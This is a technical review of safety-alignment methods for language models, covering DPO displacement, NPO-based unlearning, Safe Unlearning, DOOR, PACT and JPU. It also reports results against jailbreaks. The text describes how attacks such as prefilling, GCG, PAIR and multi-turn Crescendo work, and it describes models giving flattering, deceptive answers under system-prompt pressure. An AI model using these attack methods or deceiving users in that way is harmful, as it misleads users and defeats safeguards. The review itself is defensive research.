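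Their simplest experiments used a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the OLMo-1B model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The cause lies in how the model computes its scores. It stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with another vector that represents the text so far. A DPO step shifts the text's vector towards $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. For any third token, the log-probability therefore changes in proportion to

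$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for every such token. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, and the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share. The difference that remains can point towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 unsafe instructions, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. They labelled refusals as preferred over other responses and used a reward model to break ties. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, none of which were meant to train helpfulness, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B.

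For longer responses, they measure similarity with the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers both scored high, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised them. Adding an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Training on human-labelled pairs of responses from a variety of models did not lower refusal rates.

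So the result is a warning about near-identical pairs and doesn't show that DPO always weakens safety. A forget set that pairs a harmful answer with a refusal is safer. Still, *Suan* (2026) describes displacement as a structural fault of most methods in the DPO family. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to these losses neglecting responses that are not in the data, but accepts that DPO often improves a model's output anyway. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reviews several repairs, including a loss that stops the preferred response from losing probability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust the strength of training separately for the two responses. The unlearning methods below go further and give the refusal its own loss.

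### Safe Unlearning

Safe Unlearning, the method that Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, is the plainest version of the full recipe. Write $y^h$ for a harmful response, $y^s$ for a refusal and $r_h$ for NPO's probability ratio $r$ applied to the harmful response. The three parts are

$$\mathcal{L}_h = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r_h)\right]$$

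$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

and the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeUnlearning}} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_h + \gamma \mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_g$$

The first part is NPO without its factor of $2/\beta$. At β = 0.1 that factor is 20, so α must be 20 for this part to match standard NPO. The second part is ordinary refusal training, and the third is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call the method a lightweight extension of NPO and do not count it among their main contributions.

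Removing the parts one at a time showed what each did. Without the refusal term, Llama-3.1 and Mistral both answered harmful questions with repeated fragments such as "useruseruser". Without the retain term, Llama-3.1's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model grades out of ten, fell from 6.78 to 3.23, and Mistral's fell from 5.55 to 4.13. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by about a point at most, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the damage.

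The retain term matters because harmful answers consist largely of ordinary words that also appear in harmless ones. After training on the full loss, Llama-3.1 avoided beginning with "Here" when given a harmful request but not a harmless one. The probability of that opening fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion for a request about sabotaging a laboratory, but only from 0.934 to 0.928 for a question about Japanese business etiquette.

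### DOOR and refusals that start late

Safe Unlearning trains refusals only at the start of a response. In a *prefilling attack*, the attacker writes the first few words of the response, such as "Step 1:", and the model continues from there. Safe Unlearning does not train the model to refuse at that point, although its NPO term does make the rest of the harmful answer less likely.

DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal), which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trains for that situation directly. For each harmful prompt, the training program takes the opening tokens of a harmful response, choosing the length at random, and places them after the prompt. The target is still a refusal:

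$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x \oplus y^h_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta \log r_h)\right]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other, and $y^h_{<k}$ is the harmful opening. The first term teaches the model to break off and refuse, and the second is standard NPO. In the experiments, a cross-entropy loss on 400 ordinary instructions served as the retain term:

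$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Keeping the model's ordinary behaviour thus had four times the weight of changing its harmful behaviour.

### The argument against DPO

Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue that DPO stops teaching refusals too early. To show this, they treat each response as one item on a fixed list, with a score $s$ that the softmax function converts into a probability. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the refusal's score has gained on the harmful response's score since training began. Apart from a constant factor, DPO's update is

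$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\Delta}}\left(\nabla s_{\text{refusal}} - \nabla s_{\text{harmful}}\right)$$

The fraction starts at 0.5. With β = 0.5, the value in their experiments, it falls to 0.08 at a lead of 5 and 0.007 at a lead of 10. By then DPO has almost stopped raising the refusal's probability, regardless of how likely the refusal is.

For DOOR, leave out the harmful opening and the retain loss. Using the NPO weight $W$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the model unlearns the harmful response, the update is

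$$\nabla s_{\text{refusal}} - W\,\nabla s_{\text{harmful}} - (1 - W)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla s_y$$

The published derivation omits NPO's factor of 2, which changes the coefficients of the last two terms but not the first. The coefficient on the refusal is 1 regardless of the lead, which is why Zhao, Cai and colleagues say that DOOR's push stays constant.

That is true only of the first term. The sum at the end runs over every response, including the refusal. Collecting everything that acts on the refusal's own score gives

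$$1 - (1 - W)\,\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x)$$

Once the harmful response has a probability near 0, $W$ is also close to 0 and the push is one minus the refusal's probability, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The push is 0.8 when the refusal has a probability of 0.2, and 0.1 when it has a probability of 0.9, so it fades only as the refusal becomes likely. DPO's push, by contrast, can fade while the refusal has a probability of 0.2 and other harmful answers share the remaining 0.8.

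Treating a response as a single choice probably makes DPO look better than it is, because in a real model the lead adds up over tokens. If a 200-token refusal gains only 5% in probability at each token, the lead is already about 10, and DPO's push is nearly gone.

The assumption that scores move independently matters more. If it were true, a DPO step would always raise the refusal's probability, and displacement could not happen. The falls in probability that Razin and colleagues observed come from the weights that responses share. Zhao, Cai and colleagues also argue that DPO's update may raise the scores of responses outside the training data, whereas DOOR's last term slightly lowers all scores. But they only say that this spillover is possible, and with the missing factor of 2 restored, the last term is zero at the start of training.

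DPO's effect also depends on β. With a smaller β, DPO keeps lowering the probability of harmful responses for longer. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 with DPO at a large β, its final perplexity on the harmful responses from training was 2.7. At a small β it exceeded a million, so they count DPO with a small β as an unlearning method. The case against DPO therefore depends partly on β being large, and the DOOR experiments used only β = 0.5.

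The paper's measurements fit its main claim. After a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did. However, in the prefilling test on Llama-3-8B, training on late refusals without NPO led to an attack success rate of 7.1%, close to DOOR's 5.5% and well below DPO's 21.0%. Most of DOOR's advantage over DPO in that test therefore seems to come from its refusal term.

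### Weighting the words that matter

A refusal may run to a hundred tokens, and only a few of them turn the response around. W-DOOR, the weighted version, gives the token at position $t$ of the refusal the weight

$$w_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y^s_t \mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s_t \mid \cdot)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where the dot stands for the text before the token. Here $\pi^*$ should be an ideally safe model. Nobody has one, so Zhao, Cai and colleagues used a model trained with DPO, whose weaknesses apparently don't prevent it from showing which words matter. The refusal term becomes

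$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y^s_t \mid x \oplus y^h_{<k},\, y^s_{<t})\right]$$

With τ = 5, the value used for the main results, the weights stay fairly close to 1. If the safer model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the ratio is 30 but the weight is only about 2. If the safer model gives a token half the probability that the reference model does, the weight is 0.87. Other values of τ and a different formula for the weights made little difference to robustness.

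The published W-DOOR loss also applies NPO to each token separately, so a collapse in the first token's probability no longer stops the loss from acting on the rest of the response. W-DOOR lowered the probability of harmful tokens further into the response than DOOR did. Zhao, Cai and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which reduce the emphasis on words that refusals and harmful answers have in common. They did not test the effect of the weights separately from the effect of applying NPO to each token.

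### Choosing what to push down

DOOR and Safe Unlearning both build their forget sets with harmful responses from a model without safety restrictions and refusals from a safe one. People checked the responses in both sets and regenerated any that were in the wrong category. Even DOOR's set covers only 400 prompts. There are larger datasets of response pairs that people have compared, but the preferred response in a pair may only be the less harmful of the two.

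That problem led Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, to discard the preferred responses altogether. They found little difference in harmlessness between the two sides of a popular dataset, and a worrying share of toxic text on the preferred side. Their method, D²O (distributional dispreference optimisation), compares each human-labelled harmful response with several responses sampled from the model itself:

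$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\, m - \alpha \log r_h\right)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the same log-ratio as $\log r_h$, but averaged over the model's $K$ samples. The full formula allows different reference models for the two terms, but the experiments used the original model for both, with $K = 11$. Averaging limits the harm from any one bad sample. The samples also act as anchors, since the model has to keep its own usual responses likely while moving away from the harmful one.

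D²O lowered Alpaca-7B's harmfulness score, as measured by a reward model, from 1.36 to −4.27 (lower is safer). Without Alpaca's own samples, the loss reduces to an NPO-type loss, and the score fell only to −0.91. Ordinary DPO on the same samples reached −2.97, so averaging also helped. The result depended heavily on the moral instructions the researchers gave the model when collecting its samples. Without them, the score was 1.09, hardly better than before training. So although people labelled only the negatives, the instructions supplied much of the positive guidance. Like DPO, D²O also depends on a relative lead, so DOOR's criticism applies to it in principle.

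Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, asked whether every harmful example is worth unlearning. They took 150 random groups of 32 negative examples, unlearned each group separately from a Llama-2 model and measured the change in a reward score. Some groups made the model worse. The reason is visible in their approximation for the effect of unlearning one example $x$ with weight $\omega$:

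$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(x)$$

where $J$ is the average reward of the model's responses. Unlearning moves the weights against the gradient of the forget loss. If that direction also raises the reward, the example helps, and if it lowers the reward, the example hurts.

The U2A (Unlearning to Align) method solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to unlearn the currently selected examples. The outer problem is to add the examples with the largest estimated gain in reward and adjust their weights, with a penalty that keeps the selection small. The table shows reward scores on a harmfulness dataset, where higher is better.

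| Base method | Llama 2, all examples | Llama 2, with U2A | Llama 3.1, all examples | Llama 3.1, with U2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −19.1 | −16.0 | −18.0 | −7.6 |
| NPO | −20.0 | −19.6 | −18.0 | −13.8 |

Selection helped gradient ascent much more than it helped NPO, possibly because NPO already gives less weight to examples the model has unlearned, so a badly chosen example does less damage. U2A also needs a reward model to compute $J$, which weakens the claim that negative examples are enough. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn what to generate as well as what to avoid. Adding positive examples to U2A improved the results, which improved further as the share of positive examples grew.

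### From harmful content to deception

All of these methods assume that a harmful response is unwanted wherever it appears. Deception is harder to put in a forget set, because a model that produces a flattering lie will often give the correct answer when nobody is pressing for a different one. Unlearning has to remove the lie without removing the model's knowledge of the truth.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, therefore built examples around a change of context. Each example contains

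$$(x,\; c^+,\; c^-,\; y^D,\; y^H)$$

where $x$ is a question, $c^+$ a context that encourages deception, $c^-$ a neutral context, $y^D$ the model's deceptive answer under pressure and $y^H$ its honest answer without it. In most examples, the pressure is a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that makes agreeing with the user the goal, followed by a user who states a false belief. The others ask the model to play a role that has a reason to misstate a fact. A pair enters the set only if the model tells the truth in the neutral context and contradicts it under pressure. This filter excludes honest mistakes. It also makes the forget set specific to the model: 1,359 examples for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 2,760 for QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Training used 500 examples for each.

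They first applied NPO to the deceptive answers, with the honest answers in neutral contexts as a retain set. They then tried *counterfactual distillation*, which trains the model to give its neutral reasoning and answer even under pressure. This removed almost all the deception. But the model had copied reasoning that never mentioned the system prompt, and it began to ignore system prompts in general, including harmless requests to keep a surprise party secret or avoid commas.

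Their own method, PACT, keeps the honest answer and changes the reasoning in front of it. A short added passage $a$ acknowledges the pressure and decides not to give in to it. With $t^H$ for the model's honest reasoning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PACT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^H,\, a \oplus t^H \mid x, c^+)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid s, u)\right]$$

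The retain set consists of harmless system prompts $s$, user messages $u$ and the original model's responses $r$, and λ is 1. The table gives results on held-out questions, first for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and then for QwQ.

| Method | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, of 30 | System-prompt instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 50.4% / 66.6% | 28 / 27 | 82.4% / 94.2% |
| NPO | 25.0% / 2.5% | 25 / 18 | 82.6% / 96.6% |
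| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% / 0.7% | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5% / 1.0% | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% |

NPO was less successful on QwQ than its 2.5% suggests, because most of the flagged answers that the researchers checked had dropped the false claim but kept the flattery, telling users that their intuition was "*so close* to the truth!" On a combined measure that also counts whether the model gives the correct answer under pressure, NPO scored 0.45 out of 1 and PACT scored 0.96. NPO lowered the probability of one lie without making the truth the likely replacement, which is the gap described at the start of this section.

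PACT aims at unlearning, but its loss is ordinary fine-tuning on carefully chosen targets, with no term that lowers the probability of the deceptive answer. Its retain set covers the same kind of context as the forget set. The retain set and the added passage were both necessary. Without the retain set, QwQ kept 9 of 30 secrets, and without the added passage, its reasoning under pressure mentioned the user only 40% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the full method. The change was also easy to undo. Ten training steps on deceptive examples brought the rate of flagged answers back to 59% on QwQ and 79% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

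## How well does it stop harmful responses?

In the main study, training on 100 harmful requests cut the success of most attacks on 100 other requests to 5% or less. Unlearning is less effective against attackers who spread a request over several messages or have access to the model's internals. One research team could not get NPO to work at all. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the other training that researchers combined with NPO.

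### Requests the model had not seen

Zhang, Yang and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 200 standard requests in HarmBench for training with Safe Unlearning and kept the other 100 for testing. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and the training data contained no jailbreaks.

They then attacked the models in six ways. The first was to make the request directly, and the second was to disguise it in ten hand-written ways, such as using role-play or splitting it into parts. The next three were automated attacks that refine the prompt until the model complies: GCG; AutoDAN, which produces more readable prompts than GCG; and PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request. The sixth was to prefill the start of the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of attacks on unseen requests that succeeded.

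| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | Refusal training | Safe Unlearning | Mistral-7B, no defence | Refusal training | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25 | 17 | 0 | 67 | 34 | 1 |
| Hand-written disguises | 67.8 | 54.3 | 0.8 | 74.2 | 27.3 | 1.7 |
| AutoDAN | 91 | 78 | 1 | 94 | 77 | 4 |
| GCG | 73 | 68 | 4 | 87 | 84 | 5 |
| PAIR | 80 | 69 | 15 | 73 | 65 | 26 |
| Prefilling | 87 | 88 | 0 | 92 | 85 | 0 |

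With 100 requests per attack, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but the gaps between refusal training and Safe Unlearning are far too large to be chance. The released Llama-3.1 may be less vulnerable than the "no defence" scores in the first column suggest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the "no defence" models on the retain set of 1,000 harmless conversations to make the comparison fair, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's existing safety training.

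Safe Unlearning protected Llama almost as well on unseen requests as on those in its training set. On the training requests, GCG also succeeded 4% of the time and PAIR 14%. The gap was larger for Mistral, where PAIR succeeded 17% of the time on training requests and 26% on unseen ones.

The result also held for three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Safe Unlearning cut the success rate of the hand-written disguises from 43–46% to below 1%, and that of GCG from 53–65% to at most 5%. After refusal training, GCG still succeeded more than 60% of the time on all three. Results were similar for two other automated attacks on Llama and Mistral. GPTFuzzer's success rate fell to 1% on both models, and DRA's fell from about 75% to 7% on Llama and 14% on Mistral.

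Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this spread to untrained requests the *ripple effect*. They split one benchmark at random, so both halves contained a mixture of harms, and found that 100 varied examples can protect against other requests of broadly the same kinds. The model did not have to generalise from theft alone to bombs, although the paper's title, *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, suggests that unlearning one kind of harm removes another. On a second benchmark with 16 categories of risk, GCG still succeeded in several of them, mostly where the harm was subtle or depended on context.

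### Why the effect might spread

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to similarities among harmful answers, including in their wording. Answers to unrelated requests share opening phrases, such as "Here's a plan", and recommended steps. False identity papers, for instance, came up in both a training answer about an illegal purchase and a test answer about airport security. Unlearning reduced the probability of that step in the test answer from 0.15 to less than one in a million.

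The model also became much less likely to produce harmful steps that the training answers did not contain, so shared phrases do not explain the whole effect. In one test answer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. Llama's perplexity on the harmful answers to all the test requests rose from 1.7 to about 590,000.

The proposed cause in these cases is that the model represents harmful answers similarly. The researchers fed each answer to the original model without its question and plotted the last layer's vector for the last token in two dimensions. Harmful answers formed one cluster and harmless answers another. If two answers have similar vectors, changing the weights to make one less likely will tend to make the other less likely too. Razin and colleagues found the same kind of coupling when training against one refusal also suppressed another.

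This account is plausible, but the plot is weak evidence for it. The harmless answers were responses to harmless questions, so the clusters may reflect differences in subject matter as well as in harmfulness. The plot also can't show that closeness caused the spread. A direct test would vary how similar the training answers are to the test answers and measure whether the protection changes.

Prefilling failed on all 100 unseen requests for both models. This rules out the simpler explanation that Safe Unlearning only made the models unlikely to begin with "Here's", because an attacker who supplied that opening would then have got the rest of the answer.

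### How much of this is due to NPO?

Two other methods did about as well as Safe Unlearning. One was DPO with a small β, trained on the same harmful answers and refusals. On Llama, the hand-written disguises succeeded against it 0.2% of the time, GCG 2% and PAIR 14%. The other was Circuit Breaker, which trains a model until its internal representation of a harmful answer is at right angles to the original one. The same attacks succeeded against it 3.9%, 3% and 7% of the time, although it tended to produce nonsense where Safe Unlearning produced a refusal.

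These methods all make harmful answers very improbable. By contrast, refusal training left Llama's perplexity on the unseen harmful answers at 1.7, and DPO with a large β raised it only to 2.2. That version of DPO prevented harmful answers to every plain request, but 34% of GCG attacks still succeeded. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that a model must unlearn harmful answers thoroughly to withstand jailbreaks.

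The comparison between refusal training and the unlearning methods supports this conclusion, but perplexity does not reliably indicate how safe a model is. On Mistral, RMU, which disrupts internal activations, raised perplexity to about 4,600 but let through 14.6% of the hand-written disguises, while DPO with a large β let through 7.7% at a perplexity of only 40. On Llama, RMU had both a far lower perplexity than Safe Unlearning and a lower PAIR rate (9% against 15%).

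### DOOR's results against four attacks

Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested DOOR, which combines NPO with late refusals, and its weighted version, W-DOOR, on Llama-3-8B. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| Late refusals without NPO | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
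| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |

Adding NPO to the late refusals made little further difference to prefilling attacks but cut the success of GCG and AutoDAN by about a third. Results were similar on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where DOOR lowered GCG's success rate from 15.6% with late refusals alone to 10.6%, and prefilling's from 1.0% to 0.9%. NPO therefore seems most useful against attacks that the refusal examples do not imitate.

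GCG and AutoDAN were also weaker here than they might be in practice, because Zhao, Cai and colleagues optimised the prompts against the original model and reused them on every trained version. An attacker who could optimise prompts against the defended model would probably do better.

They also trained models with NPO but no late refusals. Under prefilling, the success rates for these models were closer to those for DPO than to those for the models trained on refusals. NPO and DPO both changed the model's predictions mainly in the first few tokens of a response. This seems to conflict with Safe Unlearning's success rates of zero in the same kind of test, since Safe Unlearning does not train on late refusals either.

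The strength of the unlearning may explain the difference. Zhao, Cai and colleagues set β to 0.5, so NPO's gradient may have faded while most tokens in a long response were almost as likely as before. The perplexities Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured imply that Safe Unlearning reduced the likelihood of responses much more. The two teams also used different models, data and judges, so this explanation is a guess.

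No version of DOOR did much against harmful requests spread over several messages. An automated attacker called Crescendo turned each request into a conversation that started innocently and moved towards the goal in small steps. The original model wrote the earlier replies, so the model under test answered only the final message, after a history of apparent cooperation. None of the training data looked like this, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest explains the poor results.

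On Llama, the methods differed by only a few conversations. Of the 94 tested, 49 succeeded against the original model, 46 against DOOR and 42 against W-DOOR. W-DOOR appeared to get more robust as conversations grew longer, but only four had more than seven turns. On Gemma, W-DOOR reduced the success rate more, from 55.4% to 34.7%, while DPO reduced it to 44.6% and DOOR only to 52.5%.

A publicly available Llama-3-8B trained with Circuit Breaker did better, letting through 21.3% of the conversations, although 33.8% of prefilling attacks succeeded against it. Its developers used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

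### Why one team could not get NPO to work

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make Google's Gemma and Gemini models ignore jailbreaks. They tried NPO as a baseline because of its strong results in an earlier paper. After much tuning they could not get it to work well on their benchmarks, and they left it out of their comparison.

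*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepBend, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text away from where they were, and compared it with NPO and other methods. NPO was the best method against attacks that need no access to the model's internals. Across five tests of such attacks, the average attack success rate against NPO was 1.2% on Mistral-7B and 1.1% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 3.5% and 3.0% against RepBend.

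However, Yousefpour and colleagues obtained those figures by training NPO with a *safe set*, while Irpan and colleagues used the version without one. The earlier results already showed a difference between the two versions. In the table, the HarmBench and WildGuardTest columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. HarmBench has 320 plain requests, and WildGuardTest has 749, some of them disguised. MT-Bench scores are out of ten.

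| Model | Training | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 50.9 | 53.0 | 7.72 |
| | Safe set alone | 4.7 | 15.5 | 5.98 |
| | NPO alone | 5.6 | 7.6 | 4.67 |
| | NPO and safe set | 0.1 | 2.8 | 7.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 22.2 | 15.5 | 7.84 |
| | Safe set alone | 1.6 | 10.2 | 6.88 |
| | NPO alone | 11.3 | 3.9 | 7.71 |
| | NPO and safe set | 2.2 | 1.0 | 7.79 |

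The safe set improved both the model's usefulness and its safety, probably because it contained refusals as well as ordinary answers. Fine-tuning on the safe set alone cut successful HarmBench requests on Mistral from 50.9% to 4.7%. Because of these refusals, the method that Yousefpour and colleagues call NPO is close to Safe Unlearning. NPO alone also reduced harmful responses in their tests, but it badly damaged Mistral's conversational ability.

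The missing safe set is therefore the most likely reason for the failure. Irpan and colleagues chose between training runs using a score that combined resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless requests. An NPO run that suppressed harmful answers but left the model unable to answer ordinary questions would score badly. They published no figures for the failed runs, so it is unclear whether the models kept giving harmful answers or became useless.

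Other differences between the studies seem less important. Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and not the layers that many researchers believe store most factual knowledge. That could make unlearning harder, but DPO, which has a preferred response to train towards, worked well under the same restriction. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from the ClearHarm benchmark on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 3.5%. The size of the forget set is also an unlikely cause, since Irpan and colleagues had between 830 and 1,330 examples and Safe Unlearning needed only 100.

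Their best method, *bias-augmented consistency training*, weakens the case for unlearning in a different way. It takes requests that the model refuses when asked plainly but answers when disguised, and fine-tunes the model to give the disguised version the same refusal as the plain one. The training uses no harmful answers. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of the ClearHarm attacks to 2.9%, and that of disguised WildGuardTest requests from 47.2% to 8.4%. The tests included both disguises used in training and new ones.

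Refusal training can stop most jailbreaks if the training set includes jailbreaks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches without training either on jailbreaks. This is a fair test of how each handles unfamiliar attacks, but it probably understates how well refusal training would work for a developer. NPO still seems to help when both approaches are trained on jailbreaks. Yousefpour and colleagues used data that contained disguised requests, and adding NPO to the safe set lowered the WildGuardTest rate from 15.5% to 2.8% on Mistral and from 10.2% to 1.0% on Llama.

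A much simpler defence did nearly as well on Llama. Adding a short instruction to refuse harmful requests before each prompt cut the attack rate to 0.3% on HarmBench and 2.3% on WildGuardTest. On Mistral, the same instruction left the rates at 20% and 38%. A low attack rate on Llama, which already has good safety training, is therefore weaker evidence for a method than the same rate on Mistral.

### Attackers with access to the model

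In tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, NPO did less well when the attacker could use the model's internals or control the start of its answer.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, NPO | Mistral-7B, RepBend | Llama-3-8B, NPO | Llama-3-8B, RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 10.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 8.8% | 0.8% | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Altered input vectors | 22.1% | 2.5% | 51.7% | 3.3% |

In the last attack, the attacker searches for vectors, rather than words, that produce a harmful answer. A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, but the attacker can also use vectors that correspond to no token. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this, but users of a chatbot cannot.

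Yousefpour and colleagues attribute the gap to NPO training only the model's outputs, whereas RepBend also changes its internal representations. That could explain the results for altered input vectors, but it can't be the whole explanation for prefilling, because Safe Unlearning also trains only outputs and reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks to zero. The extent of training may also matter. Safe Unlearning updated all the model's weights over four passes through the data, while the NPO runs here updated a small set of added weights, for 150 steps on Llama and 600 on Mistral. Llama, trained for fewer steps, was more vulnerable to prefilling than Mistral.

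### Newer methods

Two methods from 2026 are based on the idea that earlier unlearning changed the wrong weights. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) measured which weights mattered most to the output of a model that had unlearned harmful answers. In the middle layers, successful jailbreaks relied largely on different weights from plain harmful requests. The researchers argue that unlearning based on plain requests therefore leaves jailbreaks able to produce harmful answers through those other weights.

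JPU (jailbreak path unlearning) looks for such routes as training proceeds, by repeating three steps:

1. It tries jailbreaks from a collection on the current model, keeps those that the model does not reliably refuse and creates variants of them.
2. It works backwards from the probability of the word "Sure", a common start to a compliant answer, to find the connections that contribute most to it. It excludes connections that matter for ordinary text and selects the top 5%.
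3. It trains the selected connections to produce refusals and to bring the model's internal representation closer to that of safe responses. A loss on ordinary text serves as the retain term.

Wang, Jian and colleagues compared JPU with several defences, including Safe Unlearning and CKU (constrained knowledge unlearning), which applies gradient ascent while protecting selected neurons. The mixed test contains 70,000 prompts made with six kinds of jailbreak.

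| Defence | Llama-2-7B, GCG | Llama-2-7B, mixed | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 21.2% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 15.7% |
| Circuit Breaker | 4.8% | 11.2% | 3.7% | 14.8% |
| CKU | 4.2% | 8.2% | 2.7% | 14.1% |
| JPU | 0.6% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 12.2% |

JPU beat the other defences in nearly every test. The exception was AutoDAN on one set of requests for Llama-3, where JPU scored 11.2%, slightly worse than Safe Unlearning's 10.8% and CKU's 9.8%. Its lead on the mixed test may be partly because the researchers took its training requests from the same 50 requests they used to build the test, although they disguised them differently. Updating the jailbreaks during training helped, as a version trained on a fixed set of jailbreaks was consistently weaker.

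More surprisingly, Safe Unlearning lowered the mixed rate on Llama-3 by less than one point, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues had used it to almost eliminate harmful responses to hand-written disguises on Llama-3.1. The models, prompts and training runs differ, and a baseline that a rival team trains often does worse than the original. Even so, the first study's near-zero rates do not seem to carry over automatically to other collections of jailbreaks.

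JPU's loss also has no term that lowers the probability of harmful answers. JPU is refusal training on selected weights with an extra constraint on internal representations, so its success adds little to the case for NPO.

The method in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure*, called FDCU, does push harmful answers down, with gradient ascent. Li, Li and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning takes a shortcut: instead of weakening the weights that produce a harmful answer, it turns previously uninvolved weights into suppressors, which later training can easily undo. To prevent this, FDCU multiplies each weight's update by two factors:

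$$M_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 50f}, \qquad M_2 = \frac{1}{1 + 20h}$$

$f$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the retain set are to that weight. $h$ is 0 if the weight currently helps produce the harmful answer and 1 if it does not. A weight that doesn't help therefore gets about a twentieth of its normal update. Li, Li and colleagues describe this as prohibiting the shortcut, but the smaller update only makes it less likely.

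Tests of the method used prompts that combined harmful requests with a GCG attack, an AutoDAN attack or a role-play disguise, and measured the share of responses that contained refusal words.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 79.6% | 67.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.6% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| CKU | 87.7% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| CIR | 90.5% | 93.0% | 88.8% |
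| FDCU | 91.0% | 93.9% | 89.1% |

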